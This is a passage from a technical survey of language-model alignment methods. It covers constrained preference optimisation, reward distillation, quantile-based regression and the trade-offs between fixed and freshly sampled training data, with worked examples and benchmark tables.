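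Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), deliberately moves the model away from π* by adding a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the model for giving preferred responses more probability than rejected ones. In the loss, this term becomes a margin that training must achieve on top of the reward gap. In the example at β = 2, a margin of 0.48 would bring B1 level with A1. The published margin is proportional to 1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l), which would be extremely large for a response of ordinary length, so a working implementation presumably rescales it.

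The change seems to improve responses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length, CPO won 26.6% and DPO won 25.1%. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. Depending on how much of the data they used for this, DPO scored between 15% and 17% on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, and CPO between 24% and 28%. RLHF with the same reference model would also have a worse target, since π* multiplies the reference probabilities by the reward weights. The experiment is therefore good evidence for choosing a different target when the reference model is poor, but it does not show that DPO fails to reach the target it shares with RLHF.

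## Reward distillation: fitting the model to a reward model's scores

A preference label records which of two responses was preferred, but not by how much. Reward distillation replaces the label with the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model, and trains the language model until its implicit reward shows the same difference. It keeps the reward model from the usual RLHF pipeline but drops the reinforcement learning. The name comes from an older technique in which a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, a role played here by the reward model.

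### From scores to a loss

Fisch and colleagues begin, as in RLHF, by training a reward model on preference labels. They then take pairs of responses and score each response once, before the language model's training starts. Finally, they train the language model to minimise

L = E[((r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)) − (r̂(x,y1) − r̂(x,y2)))²],

where r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward and the average runs over the pairs. The loss is the squared gap between the score difference that the reward model gives and the one that the language model implies.

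As in DPO, the term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference. A loss that matched the score of a single response would have to include it.

Training then runs almost exactly as in DPO, with scores in place of labels. Scoring a response is much faster than generating one, and developers can score many responses in parallel. The pairs don't need labels, so developers can use far more pairs than annotators compared, although Fisch and colleagues reuse the labelled ones. Unlike in DPO, where one network has to serve as both reward model and language model, the reward model can be larger than the language model, since nobody needs it once training ends.

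In the four-response example with β = 1, A2 scores ln 16 and B1 scores ln 2, so the target is their difference, ln 8, or about 2.08. At the start, the implicit gap is 0 and the loss is 2.08², or about 4.32. The loss reaches zero when the ratio of A2's probability to B1's is eight times what it was under the reference model. The reference ratio is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2, so the new ratio is 1.6, which matches the aligned distribution. If training pushes the ratio above 1.6, the loss rises again.

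DPO would need many labels on this pair to settle at 2.08, because a single label pushes the gap up or down without limit. The reward model can supply that number because it was trained on thousands of other comparisons, so the quality of the target depends on how well the reward model generalises. Fisch and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which separately trained reward models were more accurate on new data than DPO's implicit reward.

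A small β magnifies both differences and errors in the scores. At β = 0.1, the same gap of 2.08 multiplies the target ratio of A2 to B1 by about a billion, and an error of 0.1 in the score difference changes that ratio by a factor of 2.7.

### When the minimum is the aligned distribution

Fisch and colleagues prove that any distribution that minimises the distillation loss, out of all possible distributions, also maximises the RLHF objective, whatever the value of β. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability, that every combination of a prompt and two responses to it has some chance of appearing in the training data, and that the reward is finite and always gives the same response the same score.

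The aligned distribution is the only minimiser of the loss. It matches every score difference, so its loss is zero. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss on every pair, so it must give every pair of responses the same probability ratio as the aligned distribution. Two distributions with the same ratios are identical, because the probabilities in each add up to one.

The theorem doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, as the corresponding result for DPO does, so the reward could be, for example, the share of tests that a program passes. The theorem also doesn't require repeated labels, because a single finite score gives a finite target.

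The condition on the training pairs is stricter than necessary. As with DPO, the pairs only have to link all the responses through some chain of comparisons. No real dataset comes close to that, so distillation has the same weakness as DPO on responses that never appear in a pair. Even a perfect reward model doesn't fix this, because the loss never uses its scores for those responses.

The theorem also takes the minimum over all possible distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. In the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, where nearly all the pairs compare the two worse responses, distillation produces the same model as DPO, and that model is worse than the reference model. Replacing labels with exact scores removes the noise in the targets, but the choice of pairs still determines which errors a limited model makes.

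Shi and colleagues showed that training a separate reward model can require far fewer preference labels than DPO, so distillation should do better when labels are scarce. The labels train only the reward model, and the later regression can use as many pairs as the developers can score. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) make the related point that learning from score differences avoids the randomness of preference labels, which allows faster convergence.

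### Squared error or soft labels

Squared error is one way to compare the two differences. Another is to turn the scores into a probability, p = σ(r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)), and use it as a soft label in DPO's loss:

L = −E[p log σ(u) + (1 − p) log σ(−u)],

where u is the difference in implicit reward. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) notes that several earlier methods had combined DPO with a reward model in this way. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls its version preference distillation and proves that the divergence KL(π*‖π) between the target and the trained model shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of samples n grows.

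DPO would have this loss if a very large panel of annotators, all following the reward model, had labelled each pair. For A2 and B1, the soft label is 8/9. The table shows how the loss on this pair changes as the implicit gap u grows.

| Implicit gap u | One hard label, A2 won | Soft label of 8/9 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| 2.08 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.56 | 8.53 |
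| 10 | 0.00005 | 1.11 | 62.7 |

The soft-label loss and the squared error have their minimum at the same gap, and *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that they are two ways of fitting the same reward-model probabilities. They differ in how strongly they correct errors. If the true score difference is 10 and the model's implicit gap is 5, the squared error is 25, but the soft-label loss is less than 0.007 above its minimum because, under Bradley–Terry, both gaps make the better response almost certain to win. Squared error therefore fits large differences more faithfully, but it also lets one badly wrong score have a large influence on training.

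IPO, the variant of DPO with a fixed target gap, is a special case of the squared loss. Fisch and colleagues obtain it by giving the preferred response a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0. Every score difference is then 1, and the loss becomes

(1 − β[log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))])².

With a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, the distillation loss is smallest when the log-ratio difference is 1/β, which matches IPO's target of 1/(2τ) when β = 2τ. But a response that wins one comparison and loses another has a reward of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so the theorem, which needs one fixed score per response, doesn't apply. This also explains why adding the label "y3 beats y1" pulled the two responses closer together in the earlier example. No three scores can differ by exactly 1 in every pair. A reward model gives each response a single score, so the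 difference for the third pair follows from the differences for the first two.

### The scale of the reward and the choice of reference

Two other groups independently arrived at the squared loss in 2024. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, call their method value-based calibration. They object that methods trained on rankings treat small and large differences in reward alike. If two responses have almost equal rewards and a third has a much higher one, a ranking gives no reason to keep the first two close in probability.

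Their loss divides each difference in reward by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. This changes the target distribution to one proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y) / (γσ_r(x))),

where σ_r(x) is the standard deviation and γ is a constant. The price of moving away from the reference model, β, is now γσ_r(x), so it differs from prompt to prompt. In the four-response example the standard deviation under the reference model is 0.62. With γ = 1 the target gap between A2 and B1 grows from 2.08 to 3.33, and A2's share of the target rises from 36% to 68%. The division makes sense if differences in spread between prompts are an accident of the reward model. If they are real, it tilts the model as strongly on a prompt where the responses are nearly equally good as on one where they differ greatly.

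Mao and colleagues started from Pythia-2.8B, drew 8 or 16 responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model and scored them with a reward model. They trained their own method, value-based calibration, on the scores and DPO on the rankings derived from those scores. This isolates the value of the information that scores add to rankings better than a comparison with human labels would, although the methods also differ in the division by the standard deviation. With GPT-4 as judge, value-based calibration's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summaries of Reddit posts. In a small check with 100 prompts and two human annotators, it won 37.5% and lost 30.5% of comparisons on dialogue, and won 45.5% and lost 28.5% on summaries.

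They attribute the larger lead on summaries to their reward model's higher accuracy there. It agreed with human labels 73% of the time on summaries and 68% on dialogue. DPO's rankings came from the same reward model, so they were also less accurate on dialogue, but a method that relies on the size of each score difference is hurt more when those sizes are wrong. DPO was also at a disadvantage because the same response in a pair is always ranked higher, which leaves its loss without a finite minimum.

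Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, use the squared loss as one step of a repeated procedure. In each round they measure the change in probability from the previous round's model, π_t, instead of from a fixed reference model. If the regression is exact, the next model is

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) exp(ηr(x,y)),

where η takes the place of 1/β. When the procedure starts from the reference model, the first round therefore aims at the ordinary aligned distribution with β = 1/η. Later rounds tilt it further, which the section on fixed and fresh data takes up.

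REBEL can also be run for a single round on a fixed dataset. In *A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching*, Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda trained Pythia-2.8B this way on dialogue and found a reward margin twice that of DPO. The aligned distribution sets a particular margin for each pair of responses, so a wider margin does not by itself mean a better approximation.

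### Learning from single responses

All these losses need at least two responses to the same prompt. With a group of K responses, one can subtract the group's average from each reward and from each implicit reward, then fit the centred implicit rewards to the centred rewards. The term β log Z is the same for every response in the group, so the subtraction cancels it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train image generators and shows that distillation on pairs is the case K = 2. When the average gives every response equal weight, the centred loss equals the average of the pairwise loss over all pairs in the group, up to a constant factor.

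If Z were known, even one response would be enough. The loss would be

(r(x,y) − β log Z(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)))².

In the example, the target for A2 alone is 2.77 − 0.81 = 1.96, its implicit reward under the aligned distribution.

Knowing Z also partly solves the problem of missing responses. Suppose again that A2 never appears in the training data. Pairs of the other three responses determine only the ratios between their probabilities, but the single-response loss determines the probabilities themselves, which are 0.200 for A1 and 0.222 each for B1 and B2. These add up to 0.644, so the remaining 0.356 must go to A2, which is its share of the aligned distribution. With a real vocabulary, the remaining probability belongs to a vast number of unseen responses, and the loss determines their total probability but not how it is divided among them.

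The difficulty is that Z depends on rare responses with high rewards. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a usable estimate of Z takes about 10^40 samples. They avoid the estimate by changing the reward. They replace each score with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. If the scores vary continuously, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, whatever the original rewards looked like. The partition function is then an elementary integral,

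Z = ∫₀¹ exp(q/β) dq = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77. A response therefore gains probability if it beats more than 77% of the reference model's responses and loses probability otherwise. No response becomes more than about ten times as likely.

Quantiles keep the order of the responses but not the distances between them, so the new target is the aligned distribution for a different reward. In the four-response example, the quantiles are 0.45 for A1, 0.95 for B1 and B2, and 1 for A2. The gap between B1 and A2 is three times the gap between A1 and B1 on the original scale, but only a tenth of it on the quantile scale. With so few distinct rewards, the integral no longer gives Z, which has to be computed by summing over the quantiles directly. Matrenok and colleagues can partly restore a preferred spacing by applying a further function to the quantile, and Z remains easy to compute.

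In practice, before training, they draw a set of reference responses for each prompt and score them, then use those scores to estimate the quantile of each training response. More reference responses gave better results. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of tests on average before training. Quantile regression raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2% and REBEL to 26.1%. Quantile regression's lead over DPO is modest relative to the reported uncertainties of 1.0 and 1.4 points. They also found that DPO produced strongly length-biased models in chat tasks, while REBEL and quantile regression, which both use the scores directly, did not.

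Other methods keep the original reward and estimate β log Z, often called the optimal value, V*, from samples. A*-PO, the method in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025), computes this estimate first and then regresses each response's implicit reward on r − V*. The logarithm makes the estimate biased, even though the average inside it is unbiased. In the four-response example, if a batch of ten draws doesn't include A2, the estimate of Z is about 1.5 instead of 2.25. Every target probability is then 1.5 times its correct value, so the targets add up to 1.5 and no model can match them all.

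The harm from an error in V* depends on where the training responses come from. A*-PO samples them from the model being trained. At the moment of sampling, a constant error then has no effect on the average gradient, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own responses. With responses from another source, the error doesn't cancel.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) applies the same regression to responses from an older copy of the model and estimates V* from a group of responses to each prompt. The estimate approaches the highest reward in the group as β approaches zero, and the average reward as β grows. Suppose one of eight answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. At β = 0.1 the estimate is 0.79, so the target is 0.21 for the correct answer and −0.79 for each wrong answer.

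One can run the regression token by token. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that matching each token's log-ratio to exact soft values also recovers the optimum, if the data cover all the choices and the model can represent that optimum. It warns that the reward of one sampled completion cannot replace a prefix's soft value, because it estimates the prefix's expected value. The same distinction between soft and expected values arises in controlled decoding.

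### Training against several reward models

Distilling one reward model copies its mistakes. To guard against this, Fisch and colleagues train against a family S of plausible reward models. Their pessimistic objective looks for the model π that does best under whichever reward model in S is least favourable to it:

max over π, min over r in S, of E_π[r] − E_ref[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Subtracting the reference model's average reward, E_ref[r], prevents a reward model from looking unfavourable merely because all its scores are low.

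For a single reward, the best achievable value of this objective is β log Z − E_ref[r], the aligned distribution's gain over the reference model. The formula for π* gives log(π_ref(y)/π*(y)) = log Z − r(y)/β. Averaging over the reference model's responses and multiplying by β turns the gain into

β KL(π_ref‖π*).

In the four-response example, it is 0.811 − 0.485 = 0.326. This is the forward KL divergence, whereas RLHF's penalty uses the reverse KL divergence.

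From this, Fisch and colleagues conclude that the pessimistic optimum is whichever of the family's aligned distributions has the smallest forward KL from the reference model. Their proof swaps the maximum and the minimum. The swap is valid if S contains every weighted average of its members, but it can fail when S is a short list of separate reward models, which their theorem allows.

Suppose that β = 1, the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and one reward model scores them 1 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 1. The pessimistic choice is the reference model, which scores 0 under both reward models. Each reward model's aligned distribution gives a probability of 0.73 to the response that reward model scores higher, and scores −0.34 under the other reward model, yet the theorem would select one of these two distributions. If S also included the average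 of the two reward models, which scores both responses 0.5, the theorem would correctly select the reference model.

The loss that they use in training is

L = min over r in S of L_distill(r, π) + γ KL(π_ref‖π).

For each small batch of examples, the method picks whichever of the plausible reward models in S the language model already matches best. It trains towards that reward model, while the forward KL term holds the language model near its starting point. With any γ above zero, this term moves the minimum away from the aligned distribution, even when S contains a single, perfect reward model. Fisch and colleagues interpret the term as a further form of pessimism, over all rewards whose differences lie close to those in S.

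The size of S also matters, because a small family may contain no good reward model. If the family is very rich, any change to the language model will be penalised by some reward model in it, so training leaves the language model almost unchanged.

### Tests with biased and unbiased data

Fisch and colleagues designed their main experiment around a known flaw in preference data, the link between a response's length and its chance of winning. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel all the pairs. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The labels all agreed with the oracle, so the bias came only from the choice of pairs.

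They started every language model and reward model from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and judged the trained models' summaries by the oracle's average score. Besides DPO and IPO, they tested distillation from a single reward model and from a family of five. They trained the five on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time.

All the methods improved on the starting model at every level of bias. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every form of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and distillation from the family of five reward models generally did best. These are the hard cases, because the oracle tends to favour longer summaries. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with only the forward KL term added did no better than the distillation methods, which suggests that the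 scores matter more than the extra regularisation.

The researchers also recorded which of the five reward models the language model matched most closely on each example. When the training data favoured short summaries, the closest match was often a reward model trained on data that favoured long ones, and vice versa. Using a family of reward models seems to work because it includes some that don't share the bias of the training pairs.

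That explanation also limits the result, because the researchers knew that length was the problem and built the five reward models to differ in that respect. When they formed a family from checkpoints of a single reward model's training, they saw no gain. A developer who doesn't know which bias the data contain would find it harder to choose the family. The oracle's score also measures only reward, so the experiment cannot show which method came closest to the aligned distribution.

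In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) provide an outside comparison of DPO and ensemble distillation. They trained Phi-3-Mini on Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 news articles. GPT-4o judged the human-written summary better than the DPO model's 58.5% of the time, better than the ensemble-distilled model's 54.4% of the time, and better than that of their own method 52.8% of the time. Their method, however, does not aim at the aligned distribution. It drops the reference model and fits the reward differences with a separate output layer instead of the implicit reward, while a second term in the loss trains the response probabilities on preference labels.

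Fisch and colleagues also ran a test without any deliberate bias, on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reward models against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| One reward model against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Five reward models against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
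| One reward model against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

In direct comparison, distillation from five reward models beat DPO only slightly, by less than three percentage points, and distillation from one reward model tied with DPO.

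## Fixed data or fresh samples: how the training responses shape the result

DPO and reward distillation learn only from the responses in their training pairs, so neither can determine the probability of a response that never appears. More often, a good response does appear, but too rarely for the model to learn much about it.

Suppose developers want DPO to learn the reward gap between A2 and B1 to within about 0.1. Annotators prefer A2 eight times out of nine, so this precision takes about 1,000 labels on the pair. If the developers draw both responses from the reference model, only one pair in 40 consists of A2 and B1, so they need about 40,000 pairs. If they could draw from the aligned distribution, about one pair in six would consist of A2 and B1, and they would need about 6,400 pairs. Reward distillation needs far fewer, because one pair of A2 and B1 with exact scores gives the gap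 of 2.08, but A2 still has to be sampled at least once.

### Coverage

Coverage is how well the training responses represent those that are likely under the aligned distribution π*. The simplest measure is the largest value of π*(y)/μ(y), where μ is the distribution the training responses come from. A high value means poor coverage. If the responses come from the reference model, the value in the example is 7.1, because π* makes A2 7.1 times as likely as the reference model does. This is also the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs to accept one response.

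*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses two stronger conditions. Global coverage limits the ratio for every model that training could produce. In the example, the limit would have to be 20, the ratio for a model that always answers A2. Local coverage limits the ratio only for models within a given KL divergence of the reference model. The aligned distribution has a divergence of 0.48, and no model that close can give A2 a probability above 0.37, so a limit of 7.4 is enough. The paper proves that offline DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with a separate reward model.

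The difference comes from the KL penalty, which is an average over the trained model's own responses. RLHF samples those responses during training, so the penalty applies wherever the model puts probability. Offline DPO never samples them, so its loss doesn't limit the probability of a response missing from the pairs, as A2 was in the earlier example. If the reference model never produces that response, the trained model can have almost exactly the right implicit rewards on all the others and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model.

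A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite but could still be very large. RLHF's advantage also depends on the assumption that the reward model's scores are bounded. If the reward model mistakenly gave the missing response an enormous score, RLHF could fail in the same way. Song and colleagues consider such a score unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalise the scores.

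Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss on fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from fresh responses, which need no labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, with GPT-4 as judge. However, with good coverage and unlimited labels, DPO's loss has its minimum at π*, so any extra penalty pulls the solution away from π* and back towards the reference model.

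Training can also change the probabilities of responses that are not in the data, because all responses share the network's parameters. Song and colleagues give an example in which three equally likely responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a model can change their probabilities only through these features. Suppose that β = 1, that the training pairs compare only the second response with the third, and that the second's reward is higher by 1. The first response differs from the second exactly as the second differs from the third, so DPO implicitly assigns the first a reward higher by 1 than the second's. The first response's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.67, while the second's falls to 0.24 and the third's to 0.09. This is correct if the true reward follows the same pattern, but otherwise DPO may raise the probability of a bad response by just as much.

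### Drawing new responses in each round

Online DPO samples pairs of responses from the model being trained, and a judge, usually a reward model or another language model, labels them. In the iterative version, developers sample a large batch, train on it, then use the updated model to sample the next batch. On-policy reward distillation works the same way but uses scores instead of labels.

Kim and colleagues analysed in January 2026 how coverage changes during this process. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences and models of the form

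π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(θ·φ(x,y)),

where φ(x,y) is a fixed list of features of the response and training adjusts only the weights θ. They also assume realisability, which means that some θ within a distance R of zero produces π* exactly. The main comparison further takes β to be roughly 1/R, which keeps the rewards bounded.

Their measure of coverage uses variances instead of probability ratios. It is the smallest number C such that the variance of any weighted sum of the features under π* is at most C times its variance under the distribution that supplies the training responses. If each response in the example has its own feature, C is 4.9 for the reference model, below the probability ratio of 7.1. In the bounds that follow, C is the largest such value over all models within a distance R of π*.

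If all the pairs come from the reference model, any learning method, including DPO, needs at least on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case to find θ to within an error ε. On-policy DPO needs on the order of C log(R/ε) or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger.

The improvement comes from a feedback loop. The first batch comes from the reference model and gives a rough estimate of θ. Models closer to π* cover it better, so the second batch is more informative and gives a closer estimate, which improves the third batch. For a model at distance r from π*, C is at most exp(2r), which is 403 at a distance of 3 and 7.4 at a distance of 1.

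If C = 1,000 and R = 5, then, ignoring constant factors, the bounds for an error of 0.1 are 100,000 labels with fixed data and about 3,900 with fresh data. For an error of 0.01, they are 10 million and 250,000. At this smaller error, the term R²/ε² dominates the fresh-data bound, so both bounds grow as 1/ε² and their ratio approaches C/R², or 40. Fresh sampling therefore removes the penalty for poor coverage, but high precision still requires many labels.

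Even with fresh sampling, the loop starts only if the first batch has at least on the order of C labels, because a smaller batch may contain too few good responses to improve the model. Rohatgi and colleagues found a similar limit for samplers that can only draw whole responses and look up their rewards. Kim and colleagues show that a mixed sampler could avoid the dependence on C and finish in two rounds. It draws half its data from a fixed distribution that varies the features as evenly as possible. Computing that distribution means working through every prompt and its possible responses, which is impractical for ordinary text.

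For on-policy reward distillation, which has no label noise, the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs in each round, so a hundred times as many pairs reduce the error a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The proof allows more general models than the analysis of DPO, but it uses a different measure of coverage and assumes that the models can represent the reward model's scores. The error stops falling when it reaches the reward model's own error divided by β. DPO has a similar floor when an imperfect judge supplies the labels, because it converges to the judge's preferences.

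### When the reference model changes too

Developers who draw responses from a new model in each round may also start measuring changes in probability from that model. REBEL does this by design, and the choice changes the target. Each exact round adds another tilt by exp(r/β), so after K rounds the result is

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(K r(x,y)/β).

In the example with β = 1, A2 has a probability of 0.356 after one round, 0.839 after two and 0.979 after three. K rounds at β are equivalent to one round at β/K, so the model increasingly concentrates its probability on the response with the highest reward as K grows. A developer who knew the number of rounds in advance could cancel this effect by multiplying β by K.

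Kim and colleagues propose two fixes. One is to draw fresh responses but always measure the implicit reward from the original reference model, as on-policy DPO normally does. The target then stays at π* in every round. The other is reward calibration, which keeps the moving reference but subtracts the part of the reward that the model has already learned:

r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) − c log(π_k(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

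With c = β, the exact solutions of the two fixes are the same. After one exact round in the example, A2's implicit reward exceeds B1's by the correct amount, 2.08, so the calibrated difference is 0 and the second round changes nothing. A smaller c weakens the correction. With c = β/2, successive rounds tilt the model by 1, 1.5 and 1.75 times r/β, approaching 2 times r/β. For any c between 0 and β, repeated rounds approach the aligned distribution for a penalty of c.

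The reference model can also move only part of the way. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a reference proportional to π_k^α π_ref^(1−α), where α = 0 keeps the original and α = 1 replaces it completely. With exact distillation, the tilt settles at 1/(1−α) times its intended strength, which is twice for α = 0.5 and ten times for α = 0.9. They prove a comparable effect for IPO and extend the analysis to DPO. They find that α = 1 leads to complete collapse when preferences have a consistent order. If preferences instead form a cycle (the first response over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first), which Bradley–Terry rules out, the model may oscillate indefinitely.

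### What win rates can and cannot reveal

Kim and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with prompts from UltraFeedback and a separate reward model. They drew two responses for each prompt. They then compared the trained models with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives the length-corrected win rates in per cent. The starting model scored 31.97.

| Training data | DPO | Preference distillation | REBEL | REBEL with calibration |
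|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 41.26 | 36.45 | 33.85 | – |
| Fresh, round 1 | 39.83 | 37.89 | 40.84 | 39.02 |
| Fresh, round 2 | 43.16 | 41.38 | 43.02 | 42.16 |
| Fresh, round 3 | 45.44 | 43.99 | 43.81 | 42.67 |
| Fresh, round 4 | – | – | 43.63 | 43.90 |
| Fresh, round 5 | – | – | 42.90 | 44.07 |

Fresh data improved every method that also had a fixed-data version, by 4 to 9 points. Some of that gain may come from having more distinct responses, not just better ones. In a companion test on Reddit summaries, the offline run repeated the first round's data five times, while the on-policy run got new data in each of its five rounds. A stricter comparison would give the offline run five batches of different responses from the reference model.

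The theory predicts faster convergence for distillation, but DPO had the highest win rate. This doesn't refute the theory, because win rates don't measure distance from π*. In the four-response example, the aligned distribution beats the reference model 64% of the time. Two rounds of REBEL with a moving reference raise the win rate to 83% but move the model away from π*, to a KL divergence of 0.50. That model scores 0.31 on the RLHF objective, less than the original reference model's 0.49.

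Finding the best response and recovering the whole aligned distribution also take different amounts of data. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) treats the two goals separately. With fixed data, the expected loss from choosing the wrong top response shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons, n, provided the best response leads all others by a clear margin. Known bounds on the shortfall in the RLHF objective shrink only as 1/n. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark long before its probabilities match the aligned distribution.

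REBEL's decline after the third round is consistent with the compounding tilt but only weak evidence for it. The drop was less than one point, and calibration finished only 0.26 points above REBEL's peak. The experiment also used a β of 0.000001 in REBEL's first round, 0.0001 in the second and 0.01 after that. With β at 0.000001, a reward difference of 0.001 should change a log probability ratio by 1,000. An exact solution would have collapsed immediately, so the regressions must have stopped far short of it.

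### Other comparisons of fixed and fresh data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the sampler received the latest weights of the model being trained. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained separate models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and on ordinary user requests. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses.

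| Training method | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, sampler updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| DPO, sampler updated every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Changing the source of the responses made a much larger difference than replacing DPO with reinforcement learning. The sampler didn't need to be fully up to date. Updating it every 100 steps still gave 58.9% on the mathematics problems, although updating that rarely was too unstable for the user requests. These results suggest that many apparent differences between DPO and PPO or its relatives come from comparing fixed data with fresh data.

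In the same experiments, following the advice to keep the reference model fixed made responses on mathematics more likely to become extremely short and less accurate. Updating the reference along with the sampler helped prevent this, so developers may accept a changing target distribution in exchange for stable training.

Fresh responses can also be worse than fixed ones. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO on either their own responses or existing ones from UltraFeedback. The same automatic judge labelled both sets. After one round, Zephyr-7B gained 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 from its own responses and 12.7 from the existing ones. The smaller Phi-2 lost 1.6 points with its own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did better with its own, gaining 9.5 points compared with 3.1 from the existing ones.

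Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing alignment into two stages. A model needs diverse responses in the early stage and good ones in the later stage. Coverage suggests a similar explanation. A weak model rarely produces good responses, so it learns little about them from its own samples, whereas a dataset from other models may contain many. After Zephyr had trained on the existing responses, a second round of training improved it by 12.5 points when it used its own responses, but by only 3.0 when it used more of the existing ones.

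The gap between online and offline training also depends on the task. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics, where online reinforcement learning reached 58.0% and offline DPO 49.1%. On a harder mathematics test, all the methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. The reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so their target was not π*.

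Shi and colleagues found a gap between DPO and RLHF when the language model cannot represent π*, and fresh data does not always close it. But if the reward model and the language model have the same limitations, online DPO can do better than both RLHF and offline DPO.

### How close this comes to reinforcement learning

Sampling fresh responses makes DPO and distillation much less simple. In each round, the model must write at least two responses to every prompt, and a judge must label or score them before training can continue. People are too slow and expensive to do this between frequent updates, so on-policy DPO usually needs a reward model after all. Repeated rounds also give the language model more chances to exploit the reward model's errors.

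Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 graphics processors for training and another 8 to generate responses. Online DPO kept some savings over GRPO, since it trains on two responses per prompt while GRPO needs a larger group. Updating the sampler less often saves more time, because many machines can then generate responses in parallel without waiting for new weights. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) goes further by generating one batch from the current model before training starts or resumes. Developers can mix this batch with existing data.

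When the model draws new pairs at every step, reward distillation becomes a form of reinforcement learning. Let a(y) = r(y) − r̂(y) be the difference between a response's reward and its implicit reward. The gradient of the squared loss, with the sampled responses held fixed, is

∇L = −2β E[(a(y1) − a(y2)) (∇log π(y1) − ∇log π(y2))].

The two responses are independent draws from π, and ∇log π averages to zero over such draws. The terms that combine one response's a with the other's gradient therefore vanish, which leaves

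∇L = −4β E[a(y) ∇log π(y)] = −4β ∇J(π),

where J is the RLHF objective. A step that lowers the distillation loss is thus, on average, a step of gradient ascent on that objective.

The match is only approximate for DPO. Shi and colleagues obtain it with a sampler that draws some response pairs from the current model. In other pairs, one response comes from a version of the model pushed further from the reference and the other from a version pulled back towards it. The approximation is good when the implicit reward differences are already close to the true ones, but it can be inaccurate when rewards are large or the fit is poor.

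## Controlled decoding: steering a frozen model token by token

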